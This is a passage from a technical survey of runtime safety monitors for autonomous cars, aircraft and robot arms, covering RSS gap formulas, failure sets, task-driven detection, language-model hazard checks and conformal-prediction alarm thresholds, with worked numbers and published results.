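A detector can identify worn brakes without determining whether the wear will hurt anyone. Weak brakes can safely stop a car moving around a depot at walking pace, but may not stop it in time behind a lorry at motorway speed. To distinguish these cases, a monitor needs a prediction of what will happen next and a limit on acceptable harm.

### How standards define unacceptable risk

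ISO 26262, the main standard for failures in the electronics and software of road vehicles, rates hazardous events on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure, rated from E0 to E4, is how often vehicles are in a situation where the failure would be dangerous. Controllability, rated from C0 to C3, is how easily the driver or other people could avoid the harm, with C3 for events difficult or impossible to control.

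Together, the ratings give an automotive safety integrity level from A to D, which determines how rigorously engineers must develop and test the parts involved. If no rating is zero, the sum of the three digits gives the level: 10 is D, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A. Lower totals require only ordinary quality management. A total loss of braking at motorway speed might rate S3, E4 and C3, which add up to 10, or level D. If the same loss is dangerous only in a situation that vehicles almost never encounter, exposure drops to E1, which lowers the total to 7 and the level to A.

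These levels help engineers decide where to focus their effort before release, but they are poorly suited to prioritising alarms because they depend partly on exposure, which is an average over many vehicles and years. Once a car is in a rare situation, the rarity no longer reduces the risk, so a monitor should judge severity and controllability as they are at that moment. A driverless car also has no driver who could take over, so only other road users are left to avoid the harm.

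ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) points out that a car without any can still crash because its software makes a bad decision. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though every part works as designed, for example because an object detector doesn't recognise a pedestrian carrying a mirror. Its aim is the absence of unreasonable risk, meaning risk that society would judge unacceptable in the given context. Developers have to choose and justify their own acceptance criteria.

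Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the rate of fatal accidents in the United States at about one per million hours of human driving, and they assume that society will accept machines only at one per billion hours. FAME's criterion, which compares an automated vehicle with a manually driven one, would allow a rate roughly a thousand times higher. These rates don't show whether a particular car is in danger at a given moment, so most runtime methods start from an event that everyone agrees is bad, such as a collision, and predict whether it will happen.

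### The distance a car needs

Suppose a car is 12 m behind another and closing at 12 m/s. Its brakes take effect after 0.3 s and then slow it at 6 m/s², while the car ahead keeps its speed. With closing speed v, delay ρ and braking a, the car needs a gap of

vρ + v²/(2a) = 12 × 0.3 + 12²/(2 × 6) = 3.6 + 12 = 15.6 m

The gap is only 12 m, so braking can no longer prevent the crash, even though the car still obeys the rule requiring a gap of at least 10 m. A useful alarm would have come at least 0.3 s earlier, when the gap was at least 15.6 m.

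A late alarm can still reduce the harm. If the car commands full braking at a gap of 12 m, it hits the other car at a closing speed of about 6.6 m/s, compared with about 8.2 m/s if it waits until the gap falls below 10 m.

Now suppose the gap is 9 m and the car ahead is pulling away at 2 m/s. The following car is breaking the rule, but if both cars hold their speeds, the gap will be back to 10 m in half a second and an alarm would be a nuisance alarm.

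The calculation needs more data than the rule does, including the closing speed, the delay and the braking strength, and an error in any of these changes the result. On a wet road that allows braking at only 4 m/s², the car needs a gap of 21.6 m. A monitor still set to 6 m/s² would raise the alarm at 15.6 m, and the cars would collide at about 6.9 m/s.

The calculation also assumes that the car ahead keeps its speed. If that car brakes hard, a 9 m gap may be too short.

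### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driving-technology company Mobileye replaced that assumption with a worst case. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas. It is based on five rules: do not hit someone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid any accident you can avoid without causing another.

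For two cars travelling in the same direction, the minimum safe gap is

d_min = max{0, v_r ρ + ½ a_accel ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_accel)² / (2 a_min) − v_f² / (2 a_max)}

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The rear car may still accelerate at up to a_accel during the response time ρ, and then brakes at a_min or more. The front car brakes at up to a_max the whole time. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last term is the distance the front car covers.

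An illustrative example uses a response time of 0.3 s, acceleration of up to 2 m/s², and braking of at least 6 m/s² for the rear car and at most 8 m/s² for the front car.

| Situation | Actual gap | Gap under the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car at 20 m/s, front car at 8 m/s | 12 m | 37.5 m |
| Rear car at 13 m/s, front car at 15 m/s | 9 m | 5.3 m |
| Both cars at 30 m/s | 15 m | 30.9 m |
| Both cars in a queue at 1.5 m/s | 4 m | 0.8 m |

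The formula gives the sensible answer in all four cases, while the 10 m rule gets every one wrong.

A gap below d_min is a "dangerous situation", and the rear car must then respond properly. During the response time it may not accelerate by more than a_accel, and afterwards it must brake at a_min or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Induction over time proves that this prevents rear-end collisions. When a safe situation becomes dangerous, the gap is just long enough for the proper response to prevent a collision. The response ends either in a safe situation or at a standstill, and the same argument applies the next time the situation becomes dangerous.

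*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover, a program that checks every logical step, to repeat the proof for motion along the road. It also derives monitors from the verified model to measure whether the behaviour of simulated cars fits the model's assumptions.

An RSS alarm means that safety is no longer guaranteed, not that a crash is coming. In the first case in the table, a gap of 25 m would set off the alarm, although the car needs only 15.6 m if the car ahead keeps its speed. Front cars seldom brake as hard as they can, so many RSS alarms will be nuisance alarms.

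How many of them a driver or passenger would have to put up with depends on the chosen values. For two cars at 30 m/s, the formula gives:

| Change to the assumptions | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| None | 30.9 m |
| Front car can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 42.1 m |
| Response time of 1 s instead of 0.3 s | 60.1 m |
| Rear car brakes at only 4 m/s² instead of 6 | 69.9 m |
| Front car can stop instantly | 87.1 m |

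Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. A high a_max covers more real situations but leads to extremely defensive driving, and a car that had to treat every car ahead as stationary could not keep up with normal traffic. If a_max is too low and the front car brakes harder than that, the proof no longer applies. They want regulators to set the values, because setting them means deciding what drivers may reasonably expect from one another. *Algorithmic Ethics (2021)*, which translates RSS into a logic of obligations and permissions, similarly treats the line between assertive and aggressive driving as a social one.

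The model also takes the gap and the speeds as given, so, like any rule about the outside world, it can't account for pedestrians the system fails to detect. Its formula compares only where the two vehicles stop, which works if the front one can brake harder than the rear one. But suppose a car at 25 m/s can brake at 8 m/s² and follows a lorry at 20 m/s that can manage only 5 m/s². Even if the car reacts instantly, it needs a gap of about 4 m to avoid hitting the lorry while both are moving, but the formula gives a gap of zero. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (2022)*, an introduction to the model's logical foundations, cites later work on uncertain perception, swerving and calibrating the parameters with recordings of real driving.

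A more basic objection to using RSS for monitoring is that RSS concerns responsibility, and people can be hurt in accidents that are someone else's fault. RSS guarantees only that a car will not cause an accident, because a car boxed in on a motorway cannot stop its neighbours from hitting it. If a lorry is about to run into the back of a stationary car, the gap ahead of the car may be safe, and a monitor that checks only that gap would not raise an alarm.

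### States that lead to failure

RSS handles a few simple movements with formulas. For a more complicated system, engineers can compute which states lead to failure. They first define the failure states, such as every position off the runway, then find all the states from which the system, under its own controller, will enter one within a set time. These states form the backward reachable tube, or failure set for short.

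Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the nearest failure state, negative if x is itself a failure. Let ζ(τ) be the state at time τ if the system starts at x and follows its controller. The value of x is

V(x) = min l(ζ(τ)) over all τ up to the time limit

and x belongs to the failure set if V(x) ≤ 0. This is the robustness value of the rule "always stay out of the failure states", applied to the predicted future instead of a recorded trace. Software computes it backwards from the time limit on a grid of states. At each step, the value of a state is the smaller of two numbers: its own distance from failure, and the value of the state to which the controller will take the system a moment later.

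The stopping-distance example illustrates the same idea. For a car closing at 12 m/s that always brakes at 6 m/s² after 0.3 s, every gap up to 15.6 m is in the failure set. If the normal controller brakes at only 4 m/s², its set extends to 21.6 m. Between 15.6 and 21.6 m, the car will crash under the normal controller but an emergency brake would prevent it, so an alarm can avert the collision. Above 21.6 m the alarm is unnecessary, and below 15.6 m it can only soften the impact.

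Whether a component's error causes harm depends partly on the situation. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma et al., 2022) gives the example of a delivery drone whose object detector fails to recognise objects that were not in its training data. Missing an unfamiliar bird far away is less likely to cause a collision than missing a nearby tree.

### The taxiing aircraft

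*Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal, 2023) used failure sets to train a monitor for a simulated Cessna that taxis along a runway at 5 m/s. A neural network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error from each image taken by a camera on the right wing. A simple formula turns the two estimates into a steering command. Leaving the runway counts as failure.

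The state consists of the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its position along the runway and its heading. No formula describes what the camera will record in each state, so Gupta and colleagues rendered the images in a flight simulator. For one runway under one set of conditions, they used a grid with 101 values of each variable, or about a million states. They passed the image for each state to TaxiNet and recorded the resulting command. They could then compute from which states the aircraft would leave the runway within 8 seconds.

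They did this for three runways, at 9 am and 9 pm, under clear and overcast skies, which gave 12 failure sets. For each condition, they drew 20,000 random states and rendered an image for each state. The software labelled an image unsafe if its state was inside the failure set and safe otherwise, so nobody had to label the 240,000 images by hand. They then trained an ordinary image classifier to predict the label from the image alone, which took about an hour on one graphics card.

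The classifier, the part that runs on the aircraft, needs no grid, simulator or knowledge of the true position. The tests took place at 5 pm, a time of day absent from the training data, on the three familiar runways and two new ones. Each cell below gives the results for the two sky conditions.

| Runway | Unsafe images detected | All images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Moses Lake (familiar) | 91.5%, 92.2% | 95.9%, 97.0% |
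| Atlanta (familiar) | 97.4%, 95.9% | 98.2%, 98.0% |
| Eielson, Alaska (familiar) | 93.2%, 93.7% | 97.7%, 98.0% |
| Newark (new) | 96.3%, 94.2% | 96.3%, 96.7% |
| San Francisco (new) | 90.3%, 90.6% | 89.7%, 90.6% |

These are strong results for a monitor that uses a single image. San Francisco was the hardest runway. In one sky condition there, overall accuracy was lower than the share of unsafe images detected, so more than 10% of the safe images must have caused an alarm.

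The classifier had identified some real causes of failure. It flagged images taken near the runway's edge and images with painted markings that TaxiNet confused with the centreline. It correctly flagged one scene by day but not at night, when the runway lights helped TaxiNet estimate its position.

Gupta and colleagues compared their labels with two methods based only on the neural network. One labels an image unsafe if the error in TaxiNet's estimate exceeds a threshold. But in some states the aircraft stayed on the runway despite a large error, while in others a small error grew until the aircraft left the runway. Changing the threshold did not fix this. The other method trains five versions of TaxiNet and raises an alarm if their estimates disagree. Sometimes the five estimates agreed but were wrong, and sometimes they disagreed in states that were safe.

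This supports judging a deviation by its effect on the whole system. But the comparison uses maps of the state space and gives no detection rates for the two alternatives, so it doesn't show how much better the new monitor is.

Most of the monitor's mistakes were on images close to the boundary of the failure set. Two nearly identical images can lie on opposite sides of this boundary, and a single image may not contain enough information to show which side it is on. The monitor also did poorly on a runway with yellow lines, which caused errors in TaxiNet and were absent from all the training runways.

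In a final test, each alarm reduced the aircraft's speed by 0.01 m/s. On one test runway, this shrank the failure set from 25.75% to 18.24% of all states, so more than two-thirds of it remained. The gentle braking may be one reason, since the complete system processes 25 images a second and would need 20 seconds and 50 m to stop the aircraft even with an alarm on every image.

The method is hard to extend to bigger systems because, with six numbers instead of three, the same grid would have about a trillion points. The failure set also contains only the kind of failure the engineers defined, so it would not include an aircraft that stays on the runway and hits a parked fuel truck.

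### Changes that make the task go worse

Another way to ignore harmless changes is to measure how well the system does its job. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) scores each attempt at a task from 0 to 1, with higher scores for worse performance. A robot that picks up mugs, for example, scores 0 for a successful grasp and 1 for a failure. New conditions count as out-of-distribution only if the robot's expected score is higher in them than in training. A change of wallpaper that leaves the expected score the same does not count, however unusual it looks.

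Nobody knows the expected cost exactly. During training, a result from learning theory called a PAC-Bayes bound gives an upper limit C̄ that holds with high probability, such as 99%. The robot then makes n attempts under the new conditions, with average cost C_new. If conditions have not become worse, the probability of an average at least this high is at most

exp(−2n (C_new − C̄)²)

whenever C_new exceeds C̄. The detector raises an alarm if this figure is 5% or less.

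For the mug-grasping robot, C̄ was 0.1. If the robot fails in three of four attempts, the average cost is 0.75 and the formula gives exp(−2 × 4 × 0.65²), or about 3%, so the alarm sounds. When someone replaced the mugs with bowls, the detector sounded the alarm after four attempts in simulation and three on a real robot arm.

Because of this guarantee, the detector is not very sensitive to moderate changes. With ten attempts, it raises an alarm only if at least five fail. If the true failure rate rises from 10% to 40%, this happens only about 37% of the time, so the detector would usually miss the increase.

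Farid and colleagues also built a version that can declare conditions no worse than in training, or answer "unknown". An engineer can limit both kinds of error, for instance by allowing a 5% chance of an alarm when nothing has got worse and a 5% chance of an all-clear when something has. Even with a 5% limit on false alarms, most alarms could be false if conditions seldom get worse.

Both versions of the task-driven detector were tested on a drone that avoids obstacles using depth images, with a penalty that rises as the drone gets closer to an obstacle. In one simulated setting, the obstacles were arranged in a new way, but the drone performed about as well as before. Two standard out-of-distribution detectors, which use the neural network's outputs, flagged 100% and 98.6% of the test sets, while the task-driven detectors flagged 0.1%.

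In a test with a real drone, a fan created wind of up to about 5 m/s. Both detectors raised an alarm at the highest wind speed, although wind is invisible in a depth image. Neither raised an alarm when the drone flew through ten environments with narrower gaps between obstacles. There was evidence that the drone was doing worse in those environments, but it was too weak to reach the alarm threshold.

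The drawback is that the detector can measure harm only after it occurs. This is acceptable when the system fails to lift a few bowls, but not when it hits a few pedestrians. Farid and colleagues suggest using predicted costs in future. The detector could also use near misses, which the drone's cost already reflects because it depends on distance instead of collisions.

A detector that relies on averages can also miss rare but serious dangers. If a delivery robot moves to a district with wider pavements and one dangerous crossing, its average penalty may fall while the risk of a fatal accident rises, and the detector would not flag the change.

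### Whether acting on the alarm would help

Even a correct prediction of failure may be useless, because the alarm may come when nothing can prevent the failure, or the response may cause more trouble than it saves. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested this for robot arms by rewinding simulated attempts and trying something else.

They recorded 1,562 attempts at household tasks, 262 of which failed, and saved the complete state of the robot and the simulator every 8 or 10 steps. They could then restart an attempt several times from a saved state, with small random disturbances to the robot's movements. In some restarts the robot continued the task directly, and in others it first performed a fixed recovery routine, in which it froze, sometimes lowered its gripper and let go, then moved back and tried again. A state counted as recoverable if the estimated chance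 of finishing the task in the remaining time was at least 50%. The estimate was deliberately cautious because most states had only four restarts.

In the main test, OpenVLA-OFT, a version of the robot policy OpenVLA, failed 66 times. Only 14 of these failures contained a state from which continuing would probably have worked, while 33 contained a state from which the recovery routine probably would have. In 32 of the 66, neither option had a good chance of success at any point, so even a perfect monitor could not have rescued these attempts with the responses available.

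The same routine gave no overall benefit to π0.5, for which 25 of 55 failures contained a recoverable state with either response. It did harm in tests with a weakened version of OpenVLA-OFT, where the number of failures that contained a recoverable state fell from 50 to 43 of 51 in one condition and from 51 to 41 of 87 in another. Whether a situation is recoverable therefore depends on how the robot can respond to it.

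Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues then calculated when it is worth stopping an attempt and starting again. They assigned a penalty of 1 to a reset and 0.1 to a typical successful attempt. On the OpenVLA-OFT test, a monitor that raises an alarm when the arm has barely moved for a while detected 88% of failures, on average 87 steps before time ran out. Each detected failure reduced the total penalty by about 0.09. A false alarm added about 1.24, because the robot had to reset and begin an attempt that might fail, so one false alarm cancelled the benefit of about 14 detected failures.

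With p for the share of attempts that fail, d for the share of failures detected, s for the saving per detected failure and c for the cost of a false alarm, stopping pays only if the false-alarm rate is below

f* = (p / (1 − p)) × d × s / c

Here p was 13.7%, which gives a false-alarm limit of 1.0%. The monitor's actual rate was 7.25%, so the robot would have done better without it. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would help only if its false-alarm rate were below about 3%.

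None of 15 combinations of monitor and test was demonstrably better than never intervening, yet the results on five common measures of detection and timing were favourable in 61 of 75 cases. This was partly because every failure in the data was a timeout, so a score that only counted elapsed time separated failures from successes perfectly.

This result is not a reason to leave a dangerous robot running, because the calculation counts only time and resets, and no attempt broke anything or injured anyone. If each failure also caused damage equivalent to one reset, and the alarm came early enough to prevent it, the same formula would give a limit of about 11%, and the monitor would be worth using. More serious harm would justify accepting more false alarms.

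Stopping also helped more often when failures were common. With a weakened policy, a monitor like SAFE, which learns from both failures and successes, reduced the total cost in three of six tests. The clearest reduction came in a test where 34% of attempts failed.

RESCUE evaluates monitors in a simulator. It cannot run on a robot in a real kitchen, because a kitchen cannot be reset to a saved state. Engineers can use it before release to choose a monitor and a response together, provided the simulator reproduces how objects fall, slip and break.

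### Asking a language model

All these methods need someone to define failure in advance, but some dangers are hard to foresee. For example, a flying taxi might correctly locate and approach its landing pad while the building underneath is on fire. Language models have general knowledge about fires, and several researchers have tried to use that knowledge.

*Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models (2023)* describes a car that detected a stream of traffic lights moving along the road because a lorry was carrying real but unlit ones. Lorries and traffic lights are ordinary, so a detector that examines each object separately would find nothing unusual. The paper proposes a monitor that turns the camera image into a written description and uses a language model to judge whether anything in it could cause trouble for the car.

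A large language model takes too long to assess every image. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) therefore splits the work into two stages. First, a small language model turns each scene description into an embedding and compares it with embeddings of earlier, uneventful scenes. This takes a few hundredths of a second on a computer that a drone can carry. If the scene is unlike any of the earlier ones, a large language model decides whether the system can continue or should choose a fallback, such as landing in a field.

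The large models were tested on written scenes for a flying taxi. Some unusual scenes were harmless, such as an aeroplane on a known flight path, and others were dangerous, such as a fighter jet nearby. "Reasoning" in the table means the model assessed each object in the scene before answering.

| Model | Dangerous scenes where it chose a fallback | Harmless scenes where it chose a fallback | Correct overall |
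|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 52% | 46% | 52% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 97% | 54% | 73% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo with reasoning | 82% | 28% | 77% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 6% | 79% |
| GPT-4 with reasoning | 89% | 10% | 90% |

GPT-4 with reasoning was the most accurate, but it still classified about one in nine dangerous scenes as harmless. The tested models are several generations old, and newer ones may well do better. But the test gave every model a correct written description of the scene, whereas on a real aircraft another model has to write that description from a camera image. If the description leaves out a hazard such as smoke, the language model's input won't show that a fallback is needed.

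Speed is the other difficulty. When Sinha and colleagues queried the models over a network from a drone's computer, responses with reasoning took 3.1 seconds on average from GPT-3.5 Turbo and 18.9 seconds from GPT-4. A car at 12 m/s travels about 227 m in 18.9 seconds.

As soon as the fast stage raises an alarm, the drone follows a path from which it can still reach every available fallback while the language model works. This usually means slowing down. In 500 simulated flights, the drone always reached the landing area that the language model chose. A planner that did not account for the model's delay succeeded in 23% of flights, and one that started planning an escape only after the model had detected danger succeeded in 15%.

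The perfect score means only that the drone could carry out the model's decision, which may have been wrong. The simulation also assumed an answer within 1.5 seconds, far less than either delay measured from the drone's computer. A drone can hover for 19 seconds if its battery allows, but a car on a motorway has no equally safe way to wait.

The fast stage's threshold is the 95th percentile of ordinary scenes, so about 5% of ordinary scenes will exceed it and be passed to the slow stage. At 20 checks a second, that would average one false alarm per second if the scenes were independent. Successive images are similar, so the alarms would come in clusters, but the slow stage's large model would still spend much of its time on harmless scenes.

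### What each method has to know

The methods need different knowledge about the system's movements (dynamics), its surroundings and the consequences of an event.

| Method | Dynamics | Surroundings | Consequences | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSS | Response time and braking strength | Gap, speeds and the hardest braking to expect from others | Every collision counts as unacceptable | The road is icy and the alarm comes too late. |
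| Failure sets | A model of the movement and the complete controller | Realistic simulated images | A list of failure states | The runway has unfamiliar markings and the monitor misses a failure. |
| Task-driven detection | None | None, but it needs several attempts under the new conditions | A cost for each attempt | The cost ignores a rare, fatal event and no alarm sounds. |
| RESCUE | A simulator that can restore earlier states | Simulated scenes and disturbances | Prices for time, resets and damage | The price of damage is too low and engineers discard a useful monitor. |
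| Language model | Very little for the judgement itself | A written description of the scene | General knowledge from its training text | The description omits the danger and the system continues. |

Detailed knowledge of a system's dynamics allows fast, early warnings, but only of failures that somebody has modelled. RSS can run many times a second because its formula covers only a few kinds of movement. A language model can recognise a danger that nobody listed, but it has little information about whether a particular vehicle can still stop. A car could use RSS for the vehicle ahead and a language model for strange scenes far enough away to give the model time to respond.

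A flooded road like the one in San Antonio would be difficult for all of these methods. If no car is ahead, RSS has nothing to calculate. A failure set would include the flood only if engineers had added deep water to the failure states and to the simulator. Task-driven detection could flag the problem, but only after several cars had got stuck. A language model could recognise the water from a good description, but whether the car can drive through it depends on the depth, which a camera image may not show.

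## Predicting violations and setting alarm thresholds

A monitor that raises its alarm only after a violation is often too late to help. For example, by the time the car breaks the 10 m rule, braking can no longer prevent a crash. To warn earlier, the monitor has to forecast the rest of the trace.

Failure sets do this with a model of the system's movements. Without such a model, engineers can train a neural network on recordings to predict the next few seconds from the last few. The monitor then checks the rule against the forecast. For example, if the gap has shrunk from 30 to 26 to 22 m over the past two seconds, a simple forecast gives 18, 14, 10 and 6 m for the next four. The monitor can then give a warning about three seconds before the gap falls below 10 m.

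*Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2023) gives another reason to forecast violations. Even if engineers have shown before release that a system is safe in 99% of runs, the current run may be among the other 1%. The monitor's observations so far in this run can help to show whether it is.

Forecasts are sometimes wrong, so the monitor needs a safety margin. A larger margin catches more violations but also raises more false alarms.

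### Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets a threshold or margin from recorded runs. Some of the robot monitors described earlier already use it. The procedure is short:

1. Choose a score for a whole run, with higher scores for stranger behaviour. If the monitor produces a score at every moment, use the highest one in the run.
2. Collect n calibration runs that played no part in training the monitor, and calculate the score of each.
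3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
4. Choose an acceptable error rate α and use the score at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold. The brackets mean rounding up.

With 19 successful runs and α = 0.05, the rank is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the highest of the 19 scores. With 18 runs, the rank rounds up to 19, but there is no 19th score, so the monitor can never raise an alarm. A 5% error rate therefore requires at least 19 runs, a 1% rate at least 99, and a 0.1% rate at least 999.

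The method works because, if a new successful run takes place under the same conditions as the 19 others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The new run therefore has a 1 in 20 chance of ranking highest and causing a false alarm, whatever the distribution of the scores.

Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) used the same numbers in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* for robots that practise surgical tasks, such as picking up a needle or pulling back tissue. Their monitor learns from successful demonstrations how the camera image should change after each command, and its score measures how badly the latest images fit what it learned. For each of four tasks, they set the threshold at the highest score from 19 successful runs. They then tested the monitor with two cameras.

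| Camera | Failures detected | False alarms in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| On the robot's wrist | 306 of 320 (95.6%) | 2 of 80 (2.5%) |
| Fixed above the workspace | 148 of 320 (46.2%) | 0 of 80 |

Both cameras had the same guarantee of at most 5% false alarms, yet one missed more than half of the failures. The calibration runs were all successes, so they contain no information about how high a failure will score. A monitor that produced random numbers would also meet the guarantee, and it would detect about 5% of failures.

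The guarantee also covers only the average across situations, so the false-alarm rate in a particular situation can be higher. Suppose one run in five takes place in poor light, where the false-alarm rate is 21%, and the rest take place in good light, where it is 1%. The average is 5%, which meets the guarantee, but a surgeon working in poor light gets false alarms at about four times that rate.

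The 5% false alarm rate is also an average over possible sets of calibration runs. The chance that all 19 runs fall within the lowest 90% of scores is 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%. The threshold then gives more than 10% false alarms, and the problem can't be detected from the 19 scores. With a few hundred runs, a rate this high would be much less likely.

The wrist camera detected most failures, but on average 0.98 seconds after they had begun. The delay ranged from 0.07 seconds when the robot lost its grip on tissue to 3.44 seconds when a task began with objects in unfamiliar positions. A one-second delay may be acceptable for a dropped ring but not for an instrument cutting in the wrong place. The monitor detected 99% of the failures the researchers caused deliberately but only 88% of those that arose naturally, and the 88% is probably the better guide to real use.

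### Forecasting whether a rule will hold

Lindemann and colleagues use conformal prediction to forecast rules in signal temporal logic. A neural network predicts the rest of the trace, and the monitor calculates the robustness value, or margin, of the predicted trace. For each calibration run, the true outcome is known, so the monitor's excess optimism is

R = ρ(x̂) − ρ(x)

where ρ(x̂) is the predicted robustness and ρ(x) the true one. Lindemann and colleagues sort these values and take the one at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, which they call C. In a new run, the true robustness is then at least ρ(x̂) − C with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

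Suppose C is 3 m for the 10 m gap rule, with δ = 0.05. If the forecast satisfies the rule with 5 m to spare, the true margin should be at least 2 m, and the monitor gives the all-clear. If the forecast has 2 m to spare, the lower bound on the true margin is −1 m, and the monitor warns even though the forecast obeys the rule.

This guarantee limits a different error from the one in the surgical study. The calibration runs include both violations and successes, and the margin protects against predicting that a run will follow the rule when it will break it. The guarantee does not limit false alarms, and a poor predictor produces a large C and a monitor that warns nearly all the time.

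The 5% is a share of all runs, so the guarantee does not mean that 95% of all-clears are correct. If the monitor clears only one run in ten, up to half of the runs it clears could end in a violation without breaking the guarantee.

Lindemann and colleagues tested the method in two simulators. In the first, an F-16 fighter manoeuvres to avoid the ground and must stay above 750 m for the next two seconds. They used 1,520 flights to train the predictor and 5,680 to calibrate it. In the second, a car takes a long left turn under one of two learned steering controllers. One rule limits its distance from the centre of the lane, and the other requires it to return promptly after a large error and stay near the centre for five seconds. They used 700 training runs and 200 calibration runs for each controller. Every test used 100 new runs and a target of 95%.

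| Test | Runs in which the bound held | False all-clears |
|---|---|---|
| F-16, altitude | 96 | 0 |
| Car, controller A, distance from centre | 95 | 1 |
| Car, controller B, distance from centre | 95 | 0 |
| Car, controller A, return to centre | 98 | 1 |
| Car, controller B, return to centre | 92 | 2 |

The results, including the 92, fit the theory, because a method that is right 95% of the time will score 92 or lower in about one test in eight. The counts in the last column show that the method is valid but not how useful it is, since a monitor that never gave the all-clear would also have no false ones.

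Each test also used a single forecast at a fixed moment, such as 2.3 seconds into the flight. A real monitor might repeat the check 20 times a second, and the chance of at least one error in a journey could then be far above 5%. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by using the highest score of the whole run.

The method described so far gives only one number for the whole rule. Lindemann and colleagues also propose an indirect version, which puts a margin around every predicted state and calculates the worst case within those margins, so an engineer can see which part of the rule is at risk and when. But all the margins have to hold at once, so the permitted error has to be divided among the time steps. With 200 steps and a total of 5%, each step gets 0.025%, which requires at least 3,999 calibration runs instead of 19. The F-16 experiment had enough data for this, but the car experiment,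 with 200 runs, did not. On the F-16, the indirect version also gave more conservative estimates than the direct one.

Both versions are easy to adapt when the rule changes, because the network predicts movements and its predictions don't depend on the rule. Engineers only need to recalculate the margin from the recordings they already have.

### When the real system differs from its simulator

Calibration runs often come from a simulator, because hundreds are needed and some may end in a crash. The guarantee then holds for the simulator, but the real system may behave differently.

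Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, extend the method to cover a limited difference. One of their measures is the total variation distance ε, the largest gap between the probabilities that the simulator and reality give to the same event. If ε is 0.1, something that happens in 5% of simulated runs could happen in up to 15% of real ones. For this measure, their correction amounts to choosing a higher rank:

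| Method | Rank of the score used as the margin |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉ |
| Robust | ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ + ε)⌉ |

They demonstrate it on the altitude of a simulated F-16, with random noise whose standard deviation is 3 ft in the calibration runs and 3.5 ft in the test runs. They used 2,000 calibration runs, a target of 80%, and an ε of 0.142. The ordinary method would use the 1,601st score and the robust one the 1,885th, which moves the margin from about the 80th percentile of errors to the 94th. Over 50 repetitions with 100 test flights each, only the robust method reached the target.

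This makes the monitor more cautious, and sometimes useless. The permitted error δ must be larger than ε. With ε at 0.142, no number of calibration runs can support a 95% guarantee, because the formula always requires a score beyond the end of the list of calibration scores. Even with ε at 0.04, a 95% guarantee requires the 99th percentile of errors and at least 99 runs.

Determining ε is a harder problem. Estimating it requires runs of the real system, but the simulator was used because those runs were scarce. Zhao and colleagues accept that the exact value is often unknown and treat ε as a setting that engineers can raise for extra protection. Their F-16 example is an easy case because they added the noise themselves and knew how large it was.

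The correction is also valid only if anything that can happen in reality can happen in the simulator, even if rarely. A driving simulator without standing water doesn't meet this condition, so the correction would not guarantee anything on a flooded road.

### Thresholds that change during a task

A robot's score may rise at certain points even when all is well, for instance as the gripper closes. A constant threshold has to sit above the highest of these normal peaks, so it can miss trouble in the quieter parts of the task. A time-varying threshold follows the normal pattern:

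δ_t = μ_t + q

Here μ_t is the average score of successful runs at time t, and q is a margin set by conformal prediction. In a simple version, q is calculated from the largest amount by which each calibration run's score exceeds μ_t at any time. If the average is 0.2 while the robot reaches for a cup and 0.6 while it grasps the cup, and q is 0.15, the thresholds are 0.35 and 0.75. A score of 0.5 then raises an alarm during the reach but not during the grasp.

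Time-varying thresholds depend on runs having similar timing. A robot that pauses for two seconds and then grasps the cup normally may exceed the threshold for reaching. Results are also mixed. When Huang and colleagues replaced their constant thresholds with time-varying ones, detection with the wrist camera fell from 95.6% to 87.5% and false alarms fell from 2.5% to zero. With the fixed camera, detection rose from 46.2% to 50.6%, but false alarms rose from zero to 5%.

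SAFE, the monitor that learns from robot policies' failures and successes, uses time-varying thresholds. In training, it treats every moment of a failed run as a failure, even the start, when the robot was still doing well. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) try to correct this in *FailureSpot*. They watched simulated runs frame by frame and marked when the robot first clearly went wrong. Because this labelling is slow, their monitor learns first from automatically detected signs of trouble, such as inconsistent or frozen movements, and then from a few labelled runs on which it was most uncertain.

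The table gives the AUROC (0.5 is chance) on tasks that were absent from training, using the better of two versions of each monitor.

| Policy | Single moments: SAFE | Single moments: FailureSpot | Whole runs: SAFE | Whole runs: FailureSpot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| π0-FAST | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| OpenVLA | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

The labels helped a great deal with π0 but not at all with OpenVLA, where neither monitor recognised failed runs much better than chance.

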